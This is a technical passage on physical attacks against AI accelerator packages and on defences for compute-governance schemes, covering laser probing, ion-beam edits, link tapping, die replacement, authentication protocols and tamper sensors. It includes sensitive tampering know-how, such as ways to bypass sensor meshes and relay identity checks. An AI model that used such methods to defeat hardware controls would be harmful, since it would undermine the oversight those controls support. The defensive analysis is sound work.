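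The size of the die also works against the attacker. Saß, Seifert and colleagues (2023), in *Modulation to the Rescue*, calculated the search for a fault location on an Intel H610 chipset, which measures 8 by 12 millimetres. With area $A$ and step size $s$, the number of positions to try is

$$N = \frac{A}{s^2} = \frac{96\ \text{mm}^2}{(1\ \mu\text{m})^2} = 9.6 \times 10^7$$

Even one quick attempt at each position would take more than three months. An accelerator die of about 800 square millimetres has eight times as many positions, and a package such as Rubin has two such dies.

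However, Saß and colleagues also showed how to shrink the search. The chipset has 12 separate power supplies. The team varied one supply at a time and used thermal and laser imaging to see which areas responded. This ruled out around 90% to 98% of the die, depending on the supply. The same reduction on an accelerator die would leave between 16 and 80 square millimetres, less than the whole chipset. The method would work less well if the security circuits shared a supply with the main arithmetic units. Every unit of a model has the same layout, so an owner with thousands of accelerators can search one and use the result on the rest.

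The need for cooling protects a training run better than it protects keys. Taking off the lid removes the path by which up to 2,300 watts leave the package, so an attacker would need another way to cool a bare Rubin die to watch it train a model at full power. The circuits that hold keys can work while the rest of the die is idle, and freezing the clock stops the switching that produces much of the heat.

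### Power wiring on the back

Backside power delivery, a change in chip manufacturing, may do more to block attacks through the back of the die than any of these limits. In today's dies, power and signal wires compete for space on the same side of the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side, where, as imec explains, tiny vertical connections link them to power rails buried beside the transistors. The transistors then lie between two sets of metal wiring. Accelerators already in service don't have this design, but according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, all the leading-edge foundries plan to offer it at 2 nanometres and below.

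*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) predicts that laser voltage probing and photon emission will stop working on such chips because light no longer reaches the transistors. The instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific largely agrees, but says an ion beam can first open a path for the light.

That exception matters because chipmakers still need to debug their products. They are reviving electron-beam probing, which has much finer resolution than optical probing but needs a direct line of sight to the circuit. In *Die Level Fault Isolation*, Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025) present its use on a device with backside power in TSMC's A16 process. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* describes locating faults in a 2-nanometre chip by imaging its heat through the power wiring, then removing layers of that wiring to reach the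 transistors.

Backside power delivery makes an attack through the back of the die considerably harder but does not prevent it. An attacker who could once scan an intact chip now has to cut into it, at some risk of breaking the power supply to the circuit under study. However, the wiring has no sensor, so it cannot detect a small hole that leaves the chip working.

### Coatings, metal patterns and light sensors

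Most defences on the die itself matter only after the lid is off. The simplest is an opaque or reflective coating on the bare silicon. Krachenfels and colleagues dismiss passive coatings because an attacker can scrape them off without consequences. They are more hopeful about active coatings, which interact with the transistors so that the chip can detect when the coating is removed. For example, the chip might shine light at the coating from inside and measure the reflection. On an accelerator, any coating would also impede cooling.

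Miki, Nagata and colleagues built a more substantial barrier, described in *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (2020). They buried a copper line in the back of a 130-nanometre cryptographic chip, wound it back and forth across the whole die, and ran a small current through it. Cutting the line stops the current and triggers an alarm. The detector takes up 0.0025% of the chip's area.

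In tests, the alarm went off when a laser cut the copper. An infrared laser aimed at the copper had no measurable effect on the silicon beneath, but one aimed at a gap disturbed it. The copper lines were 15 micrometres wide and the gaps between them 10, so a designer would have to put the sensitive registers under the lines. On a 5-nanometre chip, a line of that width would cover far more registers than it did on the test chip. The copper also reduced the key-dependent signal that a needle could pick up from the back by 26.4 decibels, or a factor of about 440 in power.

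The detector is inactive when the chip has no power. Miki and colleagues argue that this is harmless, because reading secrets or injecting faults requires a running chip, which would detect a broken line when it started up. The argument doesn't apply to permanent edits, because an owner could cut the line on an unpowered chip, alter the circuit with an ion beam and repair the line before switching the chip on. Miki and colleagues add a second, dummy line that exposes crude bypasses, but the start-up check would not detect a careful repair of the original line.

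Nagata and Miki describe a successor with deeper, denser copper lines in a separate slab of silicon bonded to the back of the chip. The chip is only 20 micrometres thick, so it tends to break when someone tries to separate the two. A sensor measures the capacitance of the copper and should respond to an approaching tool as well as to drilling or grinding. This would be a form of thinning detection, but they show the sensor's behaviour only in simulation. Power wiring on the back would also need space on the same surface.

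A laser that injects faults frees charges in the silicon, so a circuit can detect it, and Nagata and Miki measured the disturbance with on-chip monitors. Krachenfels and colleagues note that conventional silicon light sensors don't respond to the longer wavelengths used for imaging, because these free no charges. They suggest detecting the laser's local heating with temperature sensors that run independently of the main clock. Given the result of Mitard and colleagues, a designer should also require that both the sensor and the erasing circuit keep working when the supply voltage collapses.

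Other designs try to make the image unreadable. Rahman, Dipu and Mehta (2021) added concealing gates to logic cells and report high resistance to optical probing in simulation and experiment. Another defense is to move secrets around the chip. Mitard and colleagues cite evidence that this works on FPGAs, which can rearrange their own circuits, but an accelerator's circuits are mostly fixed.

Keeping keys for only a short time helps and adds little overhead. A chip can load a key, use it and overwrite it, leaving nothing for a later scan. Krachenfels and colleagues warn that some designs leave registers uncleared after an encryption finishes, so the attacker doesn't have to stop the clock. Prompt erasure limits the attacker to the moment the key is in use, but an attacker who can freeze the chip can try to do so at that moment, and the device's permanent secret still has to be stored or regenerated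 somewhere.

### Thousands of small checks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the 2025 proposal for thousands of security blocks, instead limits what an attacker can learn by imaging them. In its main design, each block generates a random number, and whoever authorizes the chip's use signs that number to issue a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, and imaging the block reveals only that key. A valid licence adds to an allowance, and each authorized operation uses some of it up. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing a small but essential function such as routing data. Some of the proposal's backup designs store secrets that optical readout could expose, but it recommends giving each block different ones.

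Repetition is the defence against the remaining attacks, faults and edits, because the attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Laser faults are poorly suited to this because a single laser source can inject only one fault at a time, according to *ATPG-Guided Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking*, and each allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. The proposal would also randomize when blocks make their checks, so that one well-timed disturbance could not disrupt all their checks.

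Ion-beam edits last, but an owner would need thousands of them per chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds that at process nodes below 7 nanometres, the features are smaller than the resolution of most common ion-beam editing tools. The resolution argument will probably weaken sooner than the argument about the number of edits, because chipmakers are now planning ion-beam access to chosen circuits at the newest nodes for their own debugging.

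The scheme's weak point is anything the blocks have in common. Thousands of separate circuits provide little protection if one wire can reset them all, or if a flaw in their shared design lets a single forged licence unlock them all. The proposal recommends mixing several designs and checking the layout for computing paths that bypass the blocks. Nobody appears to have built a prototype, so the claimed resistance to lasers and ion beams remains untested. The blocks would also only stop a chip from running without a licence, and would not protect model weights.

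## Links between compute dies, memory stacks and the interposer

An attacker can also target the wires between dies. A die-to-die link connects two pieces of silicon in one package. It consists of driver circuits on one die, receiver circuits on the other, the microbumps under both, and the wires that join them through the interposer or a bridge. In an accelerator, these links connect the compute dies to each other, to their companion chiplets and to the HBM stacks. The H100 sends its memory traffic over them unencrypted.

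### What opening the package exposes

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open standard backed by more than 140 companies, provides good public figures for die-to-die links. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) describes three versions of UCIe for different kinds of package.

| Version | Where the wires run | Bump spacing | Reach | Target energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
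| UCIe-S | Package substrate | 100–130 µm | under 25 mm | 0.5–0.75 pJ |
| UCIe-A | Interposer or silicon bridge | 25–55 µm | under 2 mm | 0.25–0.5 pJ |
| UCIe-3D | Between stacked dies | 25 µm down to under 10 µm | almost zero | under 0.05 pJ |

NVIDIA joins its compute dies with a link of its own design, but the packaging is similar to that used for UCIe-A, so the link's dimensions are probably comparable.

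According to Das Sharma, manufacturers cannot probe microbumps when they test a die, so they have to use other connections. This suggests that probe needles would also be of little use to an attacker. However, an owner can spend weeks on one unit and use an ion beam to reach a single wire, which is not practical in a factory test that has to be quick and leave the die unharmed.

An attacker may be able to read the signals on an interposer wire without touching it. The transistors that drive the wire are on the compute die, where an infrared laser can reach them from the back, and they tend to be larger than the transistors in a register. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) cites earlier work on contactless probing of chiplet interfaces as a way to eavesdrop on interposer wires. A seal that protected only the interposer could therefore leave the same signals readable through the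 back of the compute die.

The HBM interface is much wider than an ordinary memory bus. Each of Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks has 2,048 data wires. To reach 22 terabytes per second in total, each wire has to carry about

$$\frac{22 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{8 \times 2048} \approx 1.07 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}$$

Recording all the data on the memory links would take 16,384 taps, each fast enough for the links' data rate and with too little electrical load to corrupt the signal. Stealing a key would take far fewer taps, because an HBM4 stack has 32 independent channels of 64 data wires each, and a 32-byte key stored in one piece would probably cross only one channel.

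HBM stacks also have test ports, which manufacturers use to check the memory and its wiring after assembly. The HBM standards specify a serial port for this and set aside direct-access connections for the memory maker. If the package designer routes either to the solder balls, someone might be able to read the memory without opening the package. A defender would have to disable both after the final factory test.

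A less obvious exposure in UCIe is the sideband, a slow management channel that accompanies the data wires and can deliver a chiplet's first firmware. Version 3.0 allows sideband wires up to 100 millimetres long, running at 800 megahertz through the substrate, so that one director chiplet can connect directly to all the others. Das Sharma presents this as better for security, presumably because messages no longer pass through intermediate chiplets, but some of the most sensitive traffic in the package may then travel over its longest and slowest wires.

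### Reading, altering and replacing

Reading a link gives the attacker weights, program code or keys while the accelerator carries on working normally. Encryption is the usual defence.

Altering data on a link is harder than reading it because the attacker has to overpower or cut a working wire at the right moment. An attacker who succeeds could lower a stored count of computation or put back an old copy of a licence. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this. In the counter mode that AES-GCM uses, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, so an attacker who knows where the count is can change it without the key. The receiver needs an authentication tag to detect the change.

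An attacker could replace a die that enforces a rule with one that does not. The attacker would have to detach a die held by underfill and thousands of microbumps, then attach another with similar precision. This takes industrial rework equipment, which a state or a large chip company could have. Checking the new die's identity stops a simple swap, but a careful attacker could keep the genuine die running beside the package and forward identity checks to it while the replacement handled everything else.

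### How dies could authenticate one another

A protocol that dealt with all of these threats would have roughly six steps.

1. In the factory, each die's maker gives it a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The company that assembles the package records which dies belong together.
2. At power-on, the director chiplet sends each neighbour a new random number.
3. The neighbour signs this number together with a fingerprint of its firmware. The director checks the signature, the certificate, the firmware and the list of dies that belong in this package.
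4. The neighbour checks the director in the same way.
5. The two dies carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, sign it with their private keys and derive their traffic keys from the result.
6. From then on, they encrypt and authenticate their messages in the same way as the H100 and its host do over PCIe.

The list in the first step matters because an owner of thousands of accelerators has many genuine spare dies, and a laboratory may already have extracted the keys from some of them. The first four steps stop a simple replacement, but an attacker could still forward identity checks to the original die. Only the last two steps stop this attack, because the replacement die never learns the keys that protect the traffic.

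Servers already do much of the identity check with a standard protocol, SPDM. Cisco describes it as a way to authenticate devices, retrieve their certificates and measure their firmware. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) includes SPDM and firmware authentication in the software stack for a chiplet.

Researchers have proposed several lighter designs for packages whose chiplets come from different vendors. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a shared result without showing each other their inputs. Chiplets can then be authenticated without revealing their signatures to rival vendors or to the company that assembles the package. The design adds 3.05% to chip area on average and needs no dedicated security chiplet. *InterPUF* (2026) builds authentication into the interposer's wiring fabric, with an overhead of less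 than 1% that does not change with the number of chiplets.

*AuthenTree* (2025) compares its design with SAFE-SiP and two earlier designs, SECT-HI and PQC-HI. PQC-HI uses signatures meant to resist quantum computers.

| Design | Time to authenticate | Area |
|---|---|---|
| SECT-HI | 280 ms | 5.11 mm² |
| PQC-HI | 1–10 ms | no figure in mm² |
| SAFE-SiP | about 1 µs | 0.0996 mm² |
| AuthenTree | under 1 µs | 0.0071 mm² |

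Such speed matters little for an accelerator that authenticates its dies once and then trains a model for weeks, since even the slowest design adds only about a quarter of a second at start-up. The faster designs would become useful if the dies repeated the check many times a second, which would leave an attacker less time to swap a die on a running system.

### The cost of protecting the traffic

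The identity check is cheap because it is rare. Encryption and tags have to keep up with every byte.

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) reports an area of 0.059 square millimetres for a circuit that runs AES with 256-bit keys, in a 12-nanometre process. Suppose that such a circuit encrypts one 16-byte block per cycle at 1 gigahertz, or 16 gigabytes per second. A UCIe-A link at 32 gigabits per second per wire carries 1,317 gigabytes per second for each millimetre of die edge. Protecting that much traffic would take

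$$\frac{1317}{16} \approx 82\ \text{circuits}, \qquad 82 \times 0.059\ \text{mm}^2 \approx 4.8\ \text{mm}^2$$

Based on Das Sharma's density figures, the link's own circuits need only about 0.8 square millimetres for the same traffic. Encryption would therefore take around six times as much silicon at each end as the link itself. The encryption circuits would shrink considerably on a newer process, but the ratio could be worse if they are slower than assumed here.

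Encrypting and authenticating traffic on these links also adds delay. *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024) reports a delay of under 2 nanoseconds for UCIe, send and receive combined, against about 20 for PCIe. At one round per nanosecond, the 14 rounds of AES-256 would take 14 nanoseconds, but both ends can run them in advance. The authentication tag is a larger obstacle, because the receiver must either wait for the whole message before checking it or use the data first and check later. Checking later seems acceptable for most governance purposes, since little harm is done if an accelerator stops a microsecond after an attacker alters its memory, but it would be unsafe for a command that releases a key.

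Energy use is easier to bound. Stanford's *Advancing Energy Efficient AI* gives about 3.5 picojoules per bit for HBM connected through microbumps and 12 for memory on the circuit board. At Rubin's 22 terabytes per second, every extra picojoule per bit adds 176 watts, or nearly 8% of the package's maximum power. The estimate that encrypting an H100's HBM would take about 11% of its arithmetic capacity also suggests a significant overhead.

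A governance scheme could avoid most of this overhead by protecting only selected traffic. Keys, licences and usage counts occupy a tiny part of memory, so the compute die could encrypt and authenticate only the data at their addresses. Model weights make up most of the data, so hiding them incurs the full overhead.

### What UCIe and HBM4 provide now

UCIe's security features mostly concern management. Version 2.0, released in August 2024, introduced a management director, which discovers and configures the other chiplets. In the UCIe Consortium's white paper, the director also acts as the root of trust for managing the package. A presentation at Future of Memory and Storage (2025) also describes a security director, a role that designers can assign to any chiplet when testing such a system.

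Version 3.0 lets the director load each chiplet's first firmware, so a chiplet no longer needs its own external memory chip, which an attacker could tamper with. It also specifies shared wires that carry an emergency shutdown signal to every chiplet simultaneously. The wires are meant to prevent overheating, but vendors can define other events for them, and a tamper alarm would be an obvious candidate. Urgent sideband messages take at most 60 nanoseconds to transfer.

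The UCIe Consortium announced UCIe 4.0 on 12 November 2026 in a press release that TechPowerUp carried as *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*. *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets* (Peddie, 2026) lists security among the new version's four main concerns. *UCIe 4.0 Standardizes Memory Connectivity* (Wong, 2026) associates the version with secure chiplet management, a memory connection called UCIe.mem and a feature called Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State. Judging by its name, that feature would let a chiplet attest to its condition. This would help against replaced dies and altered firmware, but attestation alone doesn't hide the data on a link.

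Neither the scrambling nor the checksum on an ordinary UCIe link protects data from an attacker. The link scrambles data only to improve the electrical signal, and anyone who knows the standard can reverse it. The checksum is there to catch random errors and involves no secret, so an attacker who changes a message can calculate a new one. UCIe can carry PCIe and the related CXL protocol, so a designer could use the encryption defined for those protocols, with the drawbacks described above.

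HBM4, the memory standard that the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, includes error correction and a refresh command against row hammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighboring row. These features keep data intact in normal use and against some hostile software. The standard does not appear to define any encryption or authentication between the memory stack and the compute die. Memory makers have begun to build the bottom die of HBM4 stacks in processes meant for logic, which makes room for such functions. A stack could then authenticate itself to the compute die, which ordinary memory dies can't do.

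### Access control in the interposer

All traffic between dies passes through the interposer or its bridges, so a designer could put security checks there. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) propose an active interposer, which contains transistors as well as wires and is made by a trusted factory in an old, cheap process. They assume that some of the chiplets on top, which can come from anyone, are malicious.

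Each chiplet connects to a port in the interposer that stamps every request with a fixed identity number. The chiplet doesn't control this number, so it can't pose as another chiplet. A transaction monitor in front of the memory then checks the request against a list of rules. Each rule specifies a chiplet's processor core, a range of addresses, and whether the core may read, write or both. The monitor blocks any request that no rule allows.

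A rule stores its range as an address $A$ and a mask $M$, from which the monitor derives the two ends with simple logic:

$$A_{\text{start}} = A \land \lnot M, \qquad A_{\text{end}} = A \lor M$$

This adds no clock cycles. A second type of rule prevents a core from writing a particular value, such as a secret key, into shared memory, and adds one cycle. A small processor inside the interposer sets the rules and receives an alert whenever a monitor blocks something.

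Nabeel and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with 64 small Arm Cortex-M0 cores in four chiplets. In one test, the cores computed a Fourier transform together, and the monitors blocked a core that tried to overwrite another's result. In a second test, the monitors blocked a core that tried to copy a key into shared memory.

In *2.5D Root of Trust*, a June 2026 survey of their own designs, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues extend the idea to cache coherence, the exchange of messages that keeps processors' local copies of memory consistent. A malicious chiplet can send well-formed coherence messages about memory it isn't permitted to access, and the transaction monitors don't examine such messages. Checkers at the edge of the interposer therefore compare each message with the sender's permissions. Other checkers at the memory controllers stop broadcast messages from reaching chiplets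 that shouldn't receive them.

| | Transaction monitors (2020) | Designs surveyed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Simulated 64-core Cortex-M0 system | Simulated 64-core RISC-V system |
| Delay or slowdown | 1.13% longer critical path | about 4% with coherence checkers |
| Power | 12.95% more | 3.2% less |
| Area | 9.18% more circuit area, same die sizes | 18.5% less silicon in total |
| Comparison | Same interposer without security | Passive interposer without security |

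The savings in the last column come from moving voltage regulators and network circuits from the chiplets into the interposer. The security features still take up space.

These designs are far from ready for use in an accelerator. The critical path in the 2020 system was 9.83 nanoseconds, which allows a clock of about 100 megahertz, while a single wire to Rubin's memory carries over 10 gigabits per second. UCIe support is still future work. TSMC's CoWoS-L packages also lack a full silicon interposer to hold the monitors. Nabeel and colleagues note that a designer can confine the transistors to a small chip like those Intel uses as bridges, so this last problem may be solvable.

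Nabeel and colleagues also assume a different threat, because they trust the people who run the system and exclude physical attacks by them. An owner who could rewire the interposer would bypass the monitors, so the design still needs a tamper boundary. Its main attraction for a treaty is that a country that distrusts a foreign compute die could insist on an interposer from a factory it does trust. Far more factories can work at 65 or 90 nanometres than at the leading edge.

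Williams and colleagues object to using a separate security chiplet because it can check only the traffic that the network sends it, so a malicious chiplet or a compromised network could bypass it. This is a good argument for placing checks where traffic can't avoid them. Their proposal for protecting the memory is weaker. They describe error-correcting codes and checksums as cryptographic protection, but neither involves a secret, so the scheme depends on keeping the codes in a separate, trusted memory chip that the attacker can't reach.

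### A guarantee chiplet beneath the memory

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, a 2025 workshop paper, Petrie proposes putting an openly documented guarantee chiplet beneath each HBM stack, another place that traffic can't easily avoid. The chiplet would monitor everything the accelerator reads from and writes to the stack. It could sign statements about snapshots of memory or about the instructions the GPU received. It could also repeat randomly chosen calculations to test whether the declared workload was the real one.

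Random checking needs surprisingly little work. If the owner falsifies a fraction $p$ of the calculations and the chiplet checks $n$ of them at random, the probability of missing every false one is

$$P = (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of the calculations are falsified, 300 checks would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. A few false calculations could still go undetected, but a training run that breaks a rule would normally need many.

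Petrie wants these guarantees to hold even if the main compute die cannot be trusted. The HBM standard would let the same chiplet work with accelerators from several companies. He also argues that the chiplet would be inherently tamper-resistant because the memory dies would cover it from above and the interposer from below. Metal wiring in the memory dies would block a laser, and grinding the dies away would destroy their data.

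The argument seems sound for attacks from above that need the memory to keep working. It is less convincing for the chiplet's signing key, which might survive the loss of the memory. A laboratory could test this by removing the memory dies from working samples and checking whether the chiplet can still sign. It should repeat the test from below and from the sides, where the memory dies do not cover the chiplet.

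Replacing the whole stack would be harder to defend against. Because the design is compatible with the HBM standard, an ordinary stack without a guarantee chiplet might fit in the same place. The replacement would not produce signed reports, but the owner could keep the original stack running elsewhere and feed it invented traffic. Its chiplet would then sign reports that match this traffic but describe a workload the accelerator never ran. To prevent this, the chiplet has to verify that it is connected to a particular compute die, which brings back the need for authentication by a die that Petrie would prefer not to trust. Sensors that recognise the chiplet's physical surroundings might avoid that need.

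Rubin has eight stacks, so each chiplet could record only about an eighth of the traffic, and the chiplets would have to combine their records. They would have no record of calculations that stay within the compute die's own caches. Each chiplet's arithmetic also produces heat, and the memory dies above it lose data faster when hot. Nobody seems to have built a prototype, so these problems and the protection expected from the geometry remain untested.

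### Sensing changes through the power supply

Encryption and authentication don't detect a probe attached to a wire. In April 2025, Monfared and colleagues presented ChipletQuake, which lets one trusted chiplet detect such physical changes through the power supply it shares with its neighbours.

The method measures impedance, which is how strongly the supply voltage reacts to a change in current at a given frequency. If a chiplet draws a current $I(f)$ that alternates at frequency $f$, the voltage ripples by

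$$\Delta V(f) = Z(f) \times I(f)$$

where $Z(f)$ is the impedance. The voltage regulator and circuit board largely determine it at low frequencies, and the interposer and dies at high ones. A new wire or circuit adds capacitance and shifts the curve, even if it never switches. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) cites an earlier demonstration that nearly any probing or polishing of a chiplet, or even a scratch, alters the impedance. The same survey notes that checking a component with an electron microscope can take several hours and often requires opening it.

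ChipletQuake ran on an AMD Virtex UltraScale+ VU37P, an FPGA package with three programmable dies and 8 gigabytes of HBM. The team filled part of one die with 32 sensor blocks. Each block contains a chain of inverters that can waste power on command and a sensor that measures how far a signal travels along a row of delay elements in a fixed interval. The signal travels more slowly when the voltage drops, so the distance indicates the voltage.

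For each check, the verifier chooses a random set of inverter chains, sensors and frequencies. The chains switch at each frequency in turn while the sensors record the ripple. The verifier compares the result with a signature stored when the package was known to be good. Each combination gives a different signature, so an attacker can't answer a new check with an old recording. A remote inspector can keep the signatures and use each one only once.

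The researchers tried four kinds of change.

| Change | Location | Measurements per set |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, Fourier transform or small neural network | Neighbouring die | 500 |
| 133 connections between dies in use instead of 129 | Interposer | 1,000 |
| Same function with different internal routing | Farther die | 500 |
| Malicious addition to an encryption circuit that leaks its key | Neighbouring die | 500 |

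The first test gave visibly different profiles for the three circuits. In the other three, the sensors distinguished the altered design from the reference. Monfared and colleagues judged these differences with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its expected random error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of a set of measurements, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of measurements. The team treated any value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a real difference. Two sets from the same clean encryption circuit stayed within those limits. A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares whole distributions and doesn't assume the noise follows a bell curve. They set the threshold for this distance at a 1% significance level.

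They report no rates of false alarms or missed tampering. With 500 measurements in each set, a $t$ of 4.5 corresponds to a shift of only 0.28 standard deviations. Detecting such a small shift is impressive, but heat or ageing could easily cause one too. Even with ideal noise, $t$ would exceed 4.5 by chance about seven times in a million comparisons. If 16,000 accelerators each checked 100 frequencies a day, this would produce about 11 false alarms. Repeating the measurement would clear most of them, but it wouldn't clear an alarm caused by a lasting change in temperature.

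All the changes were to the FPGA's configuration, and nobody cut or probed the interposer. Using four more connections between dies probably alters the transistors at both ends as well as the wires, so the sensors may have responded partly to the transistors. A convincing test would compare the same package before and after someone attached a real probe.

### Sensing beside a kilowatt load

ChipletQuake can detect a circuit even when it is idle, so it is suited to finding dormant malicious hardware. Monfared and colleagues suggest it might also work while the neighbouring die is busy, but they did not test this, and no public experiment seems to have tried it beside an accelerator drawing around a kilowatt.

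A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Designers keep the supply's impedance low enough that sudden changes in current don't disturb the voltage too much:

$$Z_{\text{target}} = \frac{V \times r}{\Delta I}$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $r$ the permitted ripple and $\Delta I$ the largest sudden change in current. Take a supply of 0.8 volts, a ripple of 5% and a load that can jump by half its maximum. A 1,000-watt accelerator draws 1,250 amperes and needs an impedance of about 64 microohms. A 50-watt chip can manage with 1.28 milliohms. The same test current would therefore cause a ripple only one-twentieth as large in the accelerator.

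The accelerator's own activity can produce noise as large as the permitted 40 millivolts. Averaging removes random noise, but the number of measurements needed grows with the square of the loss in signal. If the noise stayed the same, a twentyfold loss would turn 500 measurements into 200,000. Larger inverter chains could recover some of the signal but would use more power. The calculation is less reliable at high frequencies, where the dies matter more than the supply's design target.

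Averaging is less effective against noise from an AI workload than against random noise, because training repeats the same sequence of calculations and memory transfers. This repetition can produce strong signals at the frequencies under test. The owner chooses the workload and could create such signals on purpose.

Checking when the compute dies are idle, at start-up and during short scheduled pauses, would be more practical. Pausing for one second an hour would take up about 0.03% of the accelerator's time. Someone who had attached a probe to the interposer could hardly remove it before every pause and put it back afterwards. The verifier would need signatures for several temperatures, because a die that has just stopped training is much hotter than one that has just started up. It would also need to ignore low frequencies, because replacing a voltage regulator on the circuit board could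 otherwise set off an alarm.

Even then, the method might work worst on the HBM wires, where an accelerator needs it most. Monfared and colleagues explain that the interposer can supply core logic and memory interfaces through separate power planes to reduce noise between them. That separation would also weaken a sensor's response to a probe on the HBM wires. None of their four tests changed anything in the memory or its interface. A designer could add sensors to the memory's own supply, and an experiment with a real tap on an HBM wire would show whether they respond.

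## Hybrid bonding and 3D stacking as barriers to probing

Encryption and sensors help protect links that an attacker can reach. Some accelerators already contain links that are much harder to reach, because one die sits directly on top of another and the connections between them are only micrometres long. Chipmakers stack dies this way to save energy and increase bandwidth, so any added security is a side effect.

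### From solder bumps to hybrid bonds

A hybrid bond contains no solder or underfill, unlike a microbump joint. *2nd Generation 3D V-Cache™ Enablement* (Alam, Mandalapu and colleagues, 2024) describes how AMD bonds an extra memory die to the processor die in its V-Cache processors. Each die has a flat oxide surface with slightly recessed copper pads. The oxide surfaces first stick together at room temperature through weak hydrogen bonds. Heating then turns these into permanent silicon–oxygen bonds and fuses the copper pads. The joint has no gap that a tool could enter, and it survived 2,500 temperature cycles without apparent damage.

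Pads can sit much closer together without solder between them. On a square grid with a pitch of $p$ micrometres, the number of connections per square millimetre is

$$N = \left(\frac{1000}{p}\right)^2$$

AMD's article in Chip Scale Review (2022) gives pitches from 50 down to about 36 micrometres for microbumps and 9 micrometres for AMD's hybrid bonds. *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding*, by the packaging analyst Vardaman (2025), lists the finer pitches shown in this table.

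| Connection | Pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Microbump, coarse | 50 µm | 400 |
| Microbump, fine | 36 µm | about 770 |
| Hybrid bond, AMD V-Cache | 9 µm | about 12,300 |
| Hybrid bond, finest in production at NHanced | 2.44 µm | about 168,000 |
| Hybrid bond between whole wafers, imec research | 0.4 µm | 6.25 million |

Vardaman also reports that hybrid bonding needs dies aligned to within 0.3 micrometres, compared with 3 to 10 micrometres for microbumps. This makes die replacement far less plausible. A technician can replace a soldered die by melting the solder, but melting a hybrid bond would wreck the silicon around it.

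### Which way the dies face

How much a stack shields from probing depends on how its dies are oriented. Each die has a wired face and a bare back, so two dies can be joined face to face, face to back, or back to back.

| Orientation | Position of the links | Backs facing outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Between the two wired sides | Both |
| Face to back | Between the lower die's back and the upper die's wired side | The upper die's |
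| Back to back | Between the two backs | Neither |

V-Cache is stacked face to back. The lower die faces down, as in any flip-chip package. AMD thins the back of this die until the through-silicon vias (TSVs) emerge, then bonds the memory die's wired side to it. The memory die covers the lower die's back, the side from which its transistors are vulnerable, but the memory die's own back is still exposed.

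### What a stack blocks and what it leaves open

The argument that stacking alone protects against probing has three premises: the links between dies are buried, separating the dies destroys those links, and one die shields another. Petrie's proposal to place a guarantee chiplet beneath the memory relies on similar reasoning.

The third premise has good support. While looking for faults in phone processors with a memory package stacked on top, Endrinal, Saujauddin and colleagues (2026) found that the memory completely blocked their optical instruments' view of the processor (*Innovative FA hardware solution to enable system-level debug of 3D ICs*). Heat still gets through, and Chinone and Tominaga (2025) describe ways to use it to locate faults inside stacks (*Innovative Thermal Approaches to Fault Isolation in Three-Dimensional Semiconductor Structures*). But heat spreads as it travels,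 so it is better suited to finding an active circuit than to reading its bits.

Shielding does not protect the outermost die, which tends to be left bare for cooling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the memory maker SK hynix says the logic die and the HBM stacks are both ground back to bare silicon before the cold plate goes on. The compute die and the top die of each memory stack are therefore both exposed to the optical attacks described earlier.

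An attacker who can't reach the links between dies can still target the transistors that drive them. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (Deric, Mitard and colleagues) used a laser to find the link drivers on a multi-die FPGA and read the data they were sending. This took significantly less effort than probing signals in the interior of a die. The FPGA's dies sit side by side, and their drivers send signals through microbumps and an interposer. AMD says its hybrid bonds are three times as energy-efficient as stacked microbumps, so the drivers for hybrid bonds can be smaller, and a designer can scatter them across the die. The same attack should therefore be harder on a hybrid-bonded stack, but there seems to be no published test.

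TSVs provide another way to reach buried connections. In a face-to-back stack, the upper die gets its power and outside signals through the lower one, so some of its connections continue down to the bumps on the underside. Manufacturers also have to test every die after stacking. IEEE's *Security Initiative Update*, from the group that writes the security chapter of an industry packaging roadmap, notes that this requires some access to each die.

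The second premise is the weakest, because the attacker can choose which die to destroy. Endrinal and colleagues needed to observe the processor while it ran the phone's software, which requires memory. They removed the stacked memory, destroying it, and connected an identical memory chip beside the processor. The processor then ran Android with its back exposed, exchanging data with the new memory at up to 6.3 gigabits per second.

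Their connections were about 210 micrometres apart and sat around the edge of the processor. At a 9-micrometre pitch, the same area would hold more than 500 times as many, so this method would not work on a hybrid-bonded stack. But an attacker who wants a signing key from the lower die might not need to reconnect anything, because that die gets its power from below and may well start up without the die above it.

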